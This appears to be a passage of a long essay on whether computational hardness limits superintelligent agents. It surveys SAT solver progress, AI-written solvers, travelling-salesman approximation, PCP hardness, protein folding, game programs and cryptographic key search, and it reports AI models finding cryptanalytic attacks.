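For a few problems, the two really are equally hard. One is the permanent from the previous section, computed with remainders after division by a prime number larger than n + 1. Suppose a program gives the right answer for all but a very small fraction of n × n matrices. To find the permanent of a particular matrix A that it gets wrong:

1. Choose a random matrix R.
2. Run the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R. Each of these matrices, taken alone, is completely random, so the program is probably right about all of them.
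3. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it. Work out the polynomial and set t = 0.

If a problem has a reduction like this, a ceiling argument based on the worst case can also apply to typical instances. Nobody has found such a reduction for 3-SAT or routing.

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo, later a co-author of ETH, described five possible worlds that are compatible with what theorists can prove.

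| World | What is true in it |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good, so problems in NP have fast algorithms |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but any fast procedure for generating instances almost always produces easy ones |
| Pessiland | Some fast procedures generate hard instances, but none can generate them together with their solutions |
| Minicrypt | People can generate hard instances whose solutions they know, which makes some ciphers possible, but not public-key cryptography |
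| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible too |

In Heuristica, NP-hard problems would still be hard in the worst case, but this would barely limit what an agent can do. Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, where some problems are hard on average because people designed them to be. Even there, only some sources of instances have to be hard, so ciphers could be unbreakable while every delivery company's routing problems were easy.

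### Smoothed analysis of the simplex method

Random instances are often a poor model of real ones, as the SAT results show, and worst cases can be very unusual. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced a measure of difficulty between the average case and the worst case to explain why the simplex method is usually fast in practice.

The simplex method solves linear programs, where the goal is to maximize a quantity such as profit within limits on labour, materials and so on. The allowed plans form a many-sided solid, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one until there is none. In practice it usually takes a moderate number of moves. But in 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube with n variables on which the standard version visits all 2^n corners, or about 10^15 when n is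 50.

Let T(x) be the running time on input x, and let g be random noise with a bell-curve distribution. The three measures are:

- worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all x
- average case: the average of T(x) over random x
- smoothed: the maximum over all x of the average of T(x + σg) over the noise g

An opponent chooses the input, and then each number in it changes slightly at random, by an amount that depends on σ. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. So inputs like Klee and Minty's are rare even among inputs close to them, and a small measurement error in the data would usually avoid them.

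This is a proven result, whereas the work on industrial SAT formulas has found only correlations. But most entries in real linear programs are exactly zero, and the noise in the proof would change all of those zeros. The result also doesn't show that an NP-hard problem is easy, because other algorithms already solve linear programming in polynomial time. It shows only that one method is better than it had looked. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking later extended the idea to some NP-hard problems. For example, small random changes make it easy on average to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack. Random changes to the distances don't make the travelling salesman problem easy in the same way, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms.

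### Old solvers on new computers

If real formulas behaved like the worst case, faster computers would help little, and most progress would have to come from better solvers. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the effects of newer computers and newer solvers. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many each one solved.

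| Solver | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. But each team reached 124 when counting every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that neither team clearly won, though the new solvers had a slight advantage.

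The averages also show that the two kinds of progress reinforced each other. Old solvers on the old computer averaged 53. New hardware alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. An agent with better methods may therefore gain much more from extra hardware than its rivals do. But developers tune solvers to the computers of their time, and every test ran with 512 MB of memory, which probably held the newer solvers back on the old machine. The result could also differ with another set of formulas.

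The 2025 SAT Competition gives an idea of solvers' current limits. The winner of the main track, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, and the runner-up solved 321 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The organizers look for challenging formulas every year, so these fractions don't measure how many everyday formulas a solver can handle, and scores from different years are not comparable.

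The 2026 results are a better test of hardware. A research group that took part, in SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), lists the winners of three tracks:

- one core, up to 5,000 seconds per formula: 276 solved
- 32 cores, up to 1,000 seconds: 300 solved
- 800 cores, up to 200 seconds: 301 solved

The limits per formula were 5,000, 32,000 and 160,000 core-seconds (cores multiplied by seconds). The last increase, which was fivefold, led to only one more solved formula. This is partly because 800 cores are hard to use efficiently and only one solver qualified for that track. But a gain this small is also what one would expect if the remaining formulas need exponentially more work, and it supports the view that adding hardware alone soon reaches a limit.

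### Solvers written by AI

Better methods are the other way to make progress, and AI systems now produce some of them. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models rewrite whole SAT solvers. It started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran in cycles of four stages.

1. A planning model studied earlier results and proposed changes.
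2. A coding model edited the solver, which has tens of thousands of lines of code.
3. The system compiled the new version, ran it on 115 easy formulas, and then checked its answers and proofs on harder ones. It rejected any version that made a mistake.
4. It ran the survivors on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, using 800 processors for about an hour, and returned the results to the planning model.

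After about 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's formulas, which the system had never used. Three of these versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. The competition's gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same computers.

The gain over the winner is about four per cent, and Yu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, outside the competition. The system was also less autonomous than the paper's title suggests, because people wrote the initial rules and the programs that scored each version. In a trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners human-designed, but Green and colleagues note that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had used language models to optimize an existing solver.

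SATLUTION searched for one solver that does well on all kinds of formulas. Green and colleagues instead had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, where a family is a set of formulas from the same source. The model saw 80 per cent of each family and had up to two hours to work. Green and colleagues then tested each solver on the remaining 20 per cent, against whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the formulas the model had seen.

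The new solvers did better on 121 of the 189 families. Their score was better by a geometric average of 12 times, or five times when the time for checking answers is included. The score is the average running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, so these are not pure speed-ups. On 32 families, the score improved more than a thousandfold, excluding checking time. Each solver cost about $37 to produce.

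None of this required new algorithms. According to Green and colleagues, the model chose algorithms from the published literature and often recovered the original problem, such as a network or a circuit, from the clauses. Experts could have done the same for any one family, but few had reason to spend months on it. Such solvers can also be narrow. On one family, a solver scored 10,000 times worse than the older ones because the test included a formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, which the model had never seen. On another, a 917-fold improvement became a loss once the time to check the proofs was included.

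Green and colleagues report that a general solver combining more than a hundred early versions of these specialists won the track for satisfiable formulas at the 2026 competition. Other groups have had models write related tools from scratch. Janota and Olšák's *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver with no human-written code that handles a richer logic. The solver is competitive on standard tests, but the model could not get it to produce complete proofs. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) reports a similar success with more human guidance, and identifies trust and autonomy as the main remaining problems.

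The value of a twelvefold improvement depends on where it comes from. If the running time still grows like 1.3^n, being 12 times faster adds only nine or ten to the largest n solvable in a given time. If the new solver replaces an exponential method with a polynomial one, as with the rooks, the speedup grows without limit as the formulas get larger. We can't tell these cases apart from an average over 189 families, and both probably occur.

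### What a ceiling argument needs from real tasks

Someone who claims that no superintelligence could plan a freight network much better than people do now needs evidence from real freight problems. They could collect a year of routing problems from a freight company, cut them down to different sizes, and measure how the time to find an exact solution grows with size. If the time doubled with every few extra deliveries, even for solvers written specially for that company's data, that would be good evidence for a limit on exact planning. If it grew slowly up to the size of the whole network, NP-hardness would not matter for planning that network.

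A failure of existing solvers would not be enough to show that the instances are hard, because these solvers also fail on the rook formulas. The instances have to be hard for every method, including ones that exploit patterns nobody has noticed. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at noticing such patterns, and the specialist solvers show that a lot of known structure was going unused even in formulas experts had studied for 20 years.

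However, success with past formulas is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because people don't attempt searches that look hopeless, as Aaronson points out. Engineers also build chips and programs in modules so that they can understand them, which may be why the formulas are easy. A superintelligence that searched for the shortest program with some behaviour, or for a design without modules, might face formulas more like the random ones. It could avoid many of these by building things in modules too, though they would perform somewhat worse. It couldn't do this if the instance was chosen by someone trying to keep it out, such as the designer of a cipher.

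## Checking whether an approximate answer or a different problem will do

Many tasks don't need an exact answer. A freight company whose routes are one per cent too long burns about one per cent too much fuel, which may cost less than looking for the perfect plan. For many NP-hard problems, theorists have worked out how close to the best answer a fast algorithm is guaranteed to get. The guarantees range from as close as you like to hardly better than a guess.

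### A guarantee without knowing the best answer

An algorithm for a minimization problem has approximation ratio α if, on every instance,

cost of its answer ≤ α · OPT,

where OPT is the cost of the best answer. With a ratio of 1.5, the answer is never more than 50 per cent too expensive. For maximization problems, α is below 1 and the inequality points the other way. Harsha and Charikar (2010), in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms*, raise the obvious puzzle of how anyone can guarantee this when computing OPT is itself NP-hard. The usual solution is to find something that is easy to compute and never costs more than OPT, and to compare the answer with that.

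You can use a minimum spanning tree to find an approximate answer to the travelling salesman problem. This tree is the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities, and you can build it by repeatedly adding the shortest road that doesn't close a loop. The approximation relies on the triangle inequality, which means going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third.

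1. Find the minimum spanning tree.
2. Walk around the tree, using every road once in each direction, until you are back at the start.
3. Follow the same walk, but skip cities you have already visited and go straight to the next new one. Return to the start at the end.

Let M be the length of the tree. Removing one leg from the best round trip leaves a path that connects all the cities. This path is a spanning tree, so M ≤ OPT. The walk in the second step has length 2M, and skipping cities never makes it longer, by the triangle inequality. The final trip therefore has length at most 2M, which is at most 2 · OPT.

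For example, a town might have villages 10 km to its north, east, south and west. The tree consists of the four roads from the town, so M is 40 km and the walk is 80 km. The algorithm could return a final trip of 62.4 km, the shortest possible, if the walk visits the villages in the order north, east, south, west, or one of 74.1 km, which is 19 per cent too long, if the order is north, south, east, west.

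In 1976, Nicos Christofides lowered the ratio to 1.5. His method adds the shortest set of links that pairs off the cities where an odd number of tree roads meet, instead of doubling every road. Alternate legs of the shortest round trip through just those cities give two such pairings, and the shorter one is at most OPT/2 long. The total is therefore at most M + OPT/2, which is at most 1.5 · OPT.

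Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan were the first to improve on this for the general case, in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020). *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) gives the new ratio as 1.5 − 10^−36. On a trip of 7.5 million kilometres, that tightens the guarantee by much less than the width of a proton. The algorithm may well do better than its guarantee, since the worst examples Jin and colleagues mention have a ratio of only 11/8, or 1.375.

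Restricting the distances helps more. When the distance between two cities is the number of links between them in a network, the best ratio was 1.4 for 14 years. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) gives a ratio of 89/64, about 1.391. For points on a plane, algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. But the version that Harsha and Charikar describe takes about n^(1/ε) steps to get a ratio of 1 + ε for n cities, so getting within one per cent for 1000 cities would take about 10^300 steps. Faster versions exist, but people who need good routes use heuristics.

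*Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest tour to within a factor slightly below 2. The share of the distances it reads shrinks towards zero as the number of cities grows. The paper also cites a proof, which doesn't assume P ≠ NP, that no algorithm can estimate the length arbitrarily closely without reading at least a fixed share of the distances.

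### The world tour

Heuristics do far better in practice than any of these guarantees. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is an instance with 1,904,711 locations, covering nearly every registered populated place on Earth. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long. In June 2007, the Concorde program proved that no tour is shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 3,538 km, or 0.0471 per cent, longer than the shortest possible tour.

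*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the gap as 0.0474 per cent "by 2007", but that figure comes from comparing the 2007 bound with a tour from October 2011. The gap by 2007 was about 0.055 per cent, based on a tour that the University of Waterloo dates to December 2003.

The heuristics behind these tours repeatedly replace a few legs with shorter ones, or combine parts of several good tours. Once a tour is found, Concorde's lower bound, computed with the method described earlier for the 85,900-city tour, limits how much longer it can be than the shortest tour, but only for this instance. Nobody has raised the bound since 2007, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap exists because the tour is too long and how much because the bound is too low. The record fell by only 7.6 km from October 2011 to June 2020, but two researchers took off another 14.6 km within four days in February 2021, so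 the slow progress didn't mean that there was little left to gain.

Longer computations can shrink the gap much further. The University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471* describes a tour of 2,079,471 stars that is at most 0.00074 per cent longer than the shortest possible, a gap over 60 times smaller than the world tour's. Finding the tour took two years of heuristic search, and the bound took two and a half years of work.

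So NP-hardness hardly matters for planning trips like these. But existing methods also leave little room for improvement, and no superintelligence can shorten the world tour by more than 3,538 km. Real freight planning has to deal with delivery times, breakdowns and traffic, and existing plans may be much further from the best possible ones.

### Where close answers are hard too

Without the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a fixed ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. It is NP-complete to decide whether a network of n cities has a round trip that visits each city once using only existing roads. To rule out a ratio of 1000, for example, set the distance between two cities to 1 if a road links them and to 1000n if none does. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n. If not, every tour includes a missing road and is longer than 1000n.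 An algorithm with a ratio of 1000 would return a tour of length at most 1000n in the first case, so we could tell from its answer whether the round trip exists.

This works because no instance has a cost between n and 1000n. Creating such a gap for 3-SAT is much harder. An unsatisfiable formula may fail by a single clause in a million, so an algorithm that satisfies 99 per cent of the clauses couldn't tell it from a satisfiable one. Theorists found a way around this in the early 1990s with the PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs. For every problem in NP, it provides a way of writing certificates and a randomized checker that reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the certificate is. The checker has two properties:

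- If the answer is "yes", some certificate always passes.
- If the answer is "no", every certificate fails with probability at least one half.

Spot checks don't work on an ordinary certificate for a formula, which is a list of values for its variables. If the values violate one clause in a million, a spot check will almost certainly miss the error. The new format spreads any error through the whole certificate, so 20 independent checks reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million.

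The gap comes from writing each possible check as a fixed number of 3-SAT clauses about the bits it reads. The checker uses so few random choices that the resulting formula has polynomial length. If the answer is "yes", some assignment satisfies every clause. If it is "no", every assignment fails at least half of the checks, and each failed check makes at least one clause false, so every assignment leaves at least a fixed fraction of the clauses false. An algorithm that always got close enough to the maximum number of true clauses would therefore solve every problem in NP.

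A clause with three different variables is false for only one of their eight settings, so random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple, fast procedure can always find values that do at least this well. Håstad (2002) proved in *Some optimal inapproximability results* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the maximum, such as 88 per cent, unless P = NP.

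The last step of his proof is short. Håstad first considers systems of equations that each require an even (or odd) number of three given literals to be true. He shows that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which almost all equations can hold from systems in which barely more than half can. Then he replaces each "even" equation about p, q and r with four clauses:

- p or q or not-r
- p or not-q or r
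- not-p or q or r
- not-p or not-q or not-r

If the equation holds, all four are true, and otherwise exactly three are. (The "odd" equations work the same way with one literal negated.) When almost all the equations can hold, almost all the clauses can be true. When only about half can, the fraction of true clauses is at most about

½ · 1 + ½ · ¾ = 7/8.

The formulas in the first case are not quite satisfiable, and this method can't make them fully satisfiable, because Gaussian elimination quickly detects when all the equations in a system can hold at once. According to *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems*, Håstad's limit also applies to fully satisfiable formulas. Even when a 3-SAT formula is guaranteed to have a solution, no fast algorithm can be sure of satisfying 88 per cent of its clauses. This result assumes only P ≠ NP, so refuting ETH alone would not affect it.

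NP-hard problems differ enormously in this respect.

| Problem | Best known guarantee in polynomial time | What is impossible if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack | any ratio below 1 | only a ratio of exactly 1 |
| Shortest round trip, points on a plane | any ratio above 1 | only a ratio of exactly 1 |
| Shortest round trip, triangle inequality | 1.5 − 10^−36 | anything below 111/110 |
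| Most true clauses, three literals each | 7/8 | any fixed ratio above 7/8 |
| Largest independent set among n points | 1/n, up to logarithmic factors | 1/n^0.99 |
| Shortest round trip, arbitrary distances | none | any fixed ratio |

The figure 111/110 comes from Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, who improved on 117/116. Their proof needs a small network with special properties, which they found using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. For distances that obey the triangle inequality, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 0.9 and 50 per cent above the optimum.

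### Is Walsh right about approximation?

If P ≠ NP, Walsh is right that some problems are hard even to approximate in the worst case. In that case, no fast algorithm for independent set can have a much better guarantee than returning a single vertex, however intelligent its designer.

We don't know whether he is right about the instances that an agent meets. No fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within 0.9 per cent of the optimum for every instance, but the world tour is about 19 times closer than that. The method from physics described earlier satisfied every clause, not just seven eighths of them, in random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables just below the phase transition.

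Some evidence also supports Walsh. Suppose we want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For random networks in which every point has four links, Nagda and colleagues give a fast way to prove that at most 91.6 per cent of the links can run between the groups. Under an unproven conjecture, no fast method can prove a limit below 91.1 per cent, although researchers have evidence that the true maximum is usually lower. So fast algorithms may be unable to prove tight bounds even for typical random networks.

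Some tasks also need an exact answer. When engineers use a formula to look for a fault in a chip, an assignment that satisfies 99 per cent of the clauses doesn't describe a fault. Anyone who uses Walsh's claim to argue for a limit on a particular task would have to show that the task's real instances are hard to approximate and that it needs a better answer than heuristics can find.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

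An agent can also replace the problem with an easier one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at navigating. Their owners can put barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always determine their location. Protein folding is a more demanding test, because people cited it as exponentially hard before AI made rapid progress on it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not try all its possible shapes. If each of 100 amino acids had only three possible positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, combinations. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

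Theorists usually study a simplified version of protein folding, such as Ken Dill's HP model of 1985. The model treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid, with consecutive beads on neighbouring grid points and at most one bead on each point. Each bead is either H, which repels water, or P, which doesn't. The best fold has the most contacts, which are pairs of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not along the string. For example, the string HHHH has one contact if it folds into a square and none if it is straight.

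In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. Berger and Leighton started from bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into a given number of bins. They translated the items into a string with exactly enough H beads to fill a cube, the arrangement with the most contacts. The H beads can form this cube only if the items fit into the bins. A fast algorithm by William Hart and Sorin Istrail guarantees a fold with about three eighths of the maximum number of contacts, but such a fold could look quite different from the best one.

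Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that many real problems get exponentially harder as they grow. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes one of his examples, "some important scenarios of protein folding". He also noted that computational chemistry was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. Anyone who took the exponential difficulty as a guide would have expected slow progress in predicting protein shapes, though Naam did not explicitly forecast that computers would fail to do it.

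Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such predictions on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of a carbon atom. The organizers informally consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

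AlphaFold 2 does not search through possible folds for the one with the lowest energy. It works in three steps.

1. It looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, the amino acids there are probably in contact.
2. A neural network, trained on about 170,000 known structures, combines these clues and outputs coordinates for the atoms.
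3. The network takes its own output as an additional input and refines it several times.

Berger and Leighton's theorem still holds for arbitrary strings, including ones that encode a bin-packing problem, but evolved proteins aren't arbitrary. A protein that folds slowly, or into several wrong shapes, is often useless or harmful to the organism, so natural selection tends to remove it. Aaronson made this argument in his 2005 survey and cited prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, as a sign that proteins can get stuck in the wrong shape.

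Predicting a structure from data is also a different problem from finding the best fold of a string. Known structures and related sequences contain information that the HP model leaves out. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops considerably when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, so it evidently relies on this information and has not learned a general method for folding any chain.

Later models still have many limitations. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drugs. Its developers warn that it predicts static structures, may give only one shape for a protein that changes shape when it binds to something, and sometimes predicts structure where a chain has none. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested AlphaFold on seven proteins that switch between two folds and were not in its training data, and it captured the switch in only one. None of these models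 simulates the folding process.

So Naam may still be right about some scenarios, but an exponential worst case did not mean slow progress on the proteins that biologists care about. However, AlphaFold also depended on half a century of laboratory measurements. On a problem without such data, a superintelligence might have to do the experiments first, and they take time however well it plans them.

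### Chess and Go

The hardness of board games is even better established, because it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on n × n boards takes exponential time, and John Michael Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Ordinary chess has about 10^44 legal positions, and Go on a 19 × 19 board has about 2 × 10^170. Nobody has computed perfect play from the opening position of either game. Checkers, with 5 × 10^20 positions, is the largest well-known game for which someone has done this. Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced in 2007, after 18 years of work, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

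Programs beat the best people at chess and Go anyway. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Such programs look some way ahead along the more promising lines of play and then estimate who is winning. Chess ratings measure a program's results against other players, not how close its play is to perfect.

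KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, estimates positions well enough when opponents simply try to play well, but its estimates are much less reliable when an opponent picks positions to exploit its mistakes. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat it easily. It steered the game towards a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 out of 15 games.

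## Recognizing hardness that holds: cryptography and unstructured search

Cryptography is the best place to look for a limit that would also hold for a superintelligence, because someone trying to decrypt a message can't settle for an approximate answer. With a good cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish, just as a random key does. By contrast, a delivery company can accept a route that is slightly too long, and a Go program only has to play better than its opponent.

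### Why NP-hardness is not enough for a cipher

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, usually a random string of bits. Each new key creates a new instance of the attacker's problem, which is to find the key. Nearly every instance has to be hard, because no bank could use the cipher if attackers could solve even one in a thousand. The designer also needs a fast way to create instances together with their solutions, because the recipient needs the key to read the message.

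NP-hardness guarantees neither of these. If P ≠ NP, some instances of an NP-hard problem are hard, but they might be only one in a billion. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-complete problem called subset sum, in which the task is to find numbers on a list that add up to a given total. A toy version works like this.

1. The recipient chooses a private list in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 15. It is easy to find which of these numbers make up a total by starting with the largest.
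2. The recipient multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 31. This gives 3, 20, 26, 7, which is the public list.
3. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 36.
4. The recipient multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets a remainder of 24. Only 2 + 7 + 15 makes 24, so the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1.

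The public list is always an easy list disguised to look like any other list of numbers. In 1982, Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method for undoing the disguise. His method works only on the instances that the cipher produces, so it does not solve subset sum in general, which is still NP-complete.

The public-key ciphers in use today don't rely on NP-hard problems. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, which is probably not NP-hard. No one has proved that AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key, is hard to break, even assuming P ≠ NP. People trust it because decades of attacks have failed.

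### Guessing a key

Suppose an attacker's best method is to try every key. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible 128-bit keys. At 10^18 trials a second, trying them all takes 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, which is almost 800 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but barely increases the user's.

For a 256-bit key, the same machine would need about 4 × 10^51 years. People often support such figures with physical limits, which apply to every possible machine. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, this is 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. If each trial erased only one bit, trying all 256-bit keys would take 3 × 10^54 joules, about as much as 25 billion stars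 like the Sun give off in their lifetimes.

For 128-bit keys, however, the same calculation gives only the energy a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 100 days. Real trials would take far more energy, but Landauer's bound alone doesn't rule out a brute-force search for a 128-bit key. The bound also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could reverse all its steps would in principle avoid most of this energy use.

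In 1962, Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum theory to argue that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. If testing a key required processing only one bit, a one-kilogram computer at this limit would need 3 × 10^19 years to try every 256-bit key, but a computer with the mass of the Earth would need less than three minutes. For a 512-bit key, the Earth-sized computer would need about 5 × 10^71 years. Nobody knows how to build anything close to these machines, so an attacker who can only guess would run into engineering limits long before Bremermann's.

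### Grover's algorithm

Quantum computers can search faster than this. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the keys, each with an amplitude whose square is the probability of getting that key when someone measures the machine. Measuring immediately would give a random key, so Lov Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, first increases the amplitude of the correct key. With four possible keys, it works as follows.

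1. Give every key an amplitude of ½, which means a probability of ¼.
2. Test the keys in combination, flipping the sign of the correct key's amplitude. The amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼.
3. Reflect each amplitude about the average, so that a becomes 2 × ¼ − a. The three wrong keys now have amplitude 0, and the correct one has amplitude 1.

Measuring the machine now gives the correct key after a single test, whereas guessing could take three. With N keys, the algorithm repeats the last two steps about (π/4)√N times. For a 128-bit key, √N is 2^64, so Grover's algorithm halves the exponent from 128 to 64.

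This comes to about 1.4 × 10^19 rounds, which must run one after another. A quantum computer running a billion rounds a second, far beyond any existing machine, would take about 460 years. Sharing the work helps less than in ordinary search, because 100 machines are only ten times as fast as one. Finishing within a year would take about 210,000 machines. Doubling the key to 256 bits brings the number of rounds back up to about 2^128.

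Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm that can only test keys can beat this by more than a constant factor. The proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. This is about the strongest case there is for a computational ceiling, because a superintelligence that could only test keys would need as many tests as anyone else.

### Searches with a shortcut

These figures apply only if a failed trial reveals only that the guess was wrong. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 trials are enough. Similarly, someone who could check each bit of a 128-bit key separately would need at most 128 trials. The search is hard only if there is no such structure to exploit, and intelligence is useful for finding structure.

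We can prove that no shortcut exists for breaking one cipher, the one-time pad. It combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. An encrypted five-letter word decrypts to "north" with one key, "south" with another, and every other five-letter word with some other key. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text therefore reveals nothing about the message except its length, so even unlimited computing power would not help an attacker. People rarely use this cipher because the secret key they share must be as long as all the text they want to send.

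Other ciphers have short keys and follow published procedures, and nobody has proved that those procedures have no exploitable structure. SIDH, a way for two people to agree on a key over a public line, did have exploitable structure. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it in 2011 as a defence against quantum computers. Each person takes a secret path through a huge network of elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. Each then publishes the curve where their path ended, along with some extra points that the two need to arrive at the same key.

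In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used those extra points to recover the secret path in SIKE, a version of SIDH that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a standard. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* reports that the attack took less than an hour on a single ordinary computer and used a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 about gluing two elliptic curves together. SIKE's designers had meant its smallest version to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, so the attack reduced an estimate comparable to the 10^13 years above to less than an hour.

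The theorem had been in print for 25 years, and Kani said his work had nothing to do with cryptography. A superintelligence that knew the whole mathematical literature would be well placed to find connections like this one.

### What AI systems had found by July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, another candidate for a NIST standard. HAWK produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Breaking it means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry would roughly halve the number of dimensions an attacker must handle, and the model found such a symmetry.

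The estimated number of steps needed to attack HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of 585 years, though real steps take longer. According to The Hacker News, HAWK-256 was only a challenge for attackers, and the sizes proposed for use were HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108 steps, which would still take ten million years at 10^18 steps a second. The attack still takes exponential time, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, and HAWK's designers have withdrawn the scheme.

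HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and its supervisor was not an expert on lattices.

The same model also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the message in ten rounds, and this attack works only against seven. It also requires the attacker to get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted, so it is no threat to anyone. In its first attempts, the model reported nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, but it found the improvement after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. This is a small example of the bias Aaronson described, where searches that look hopeless don't get tried.

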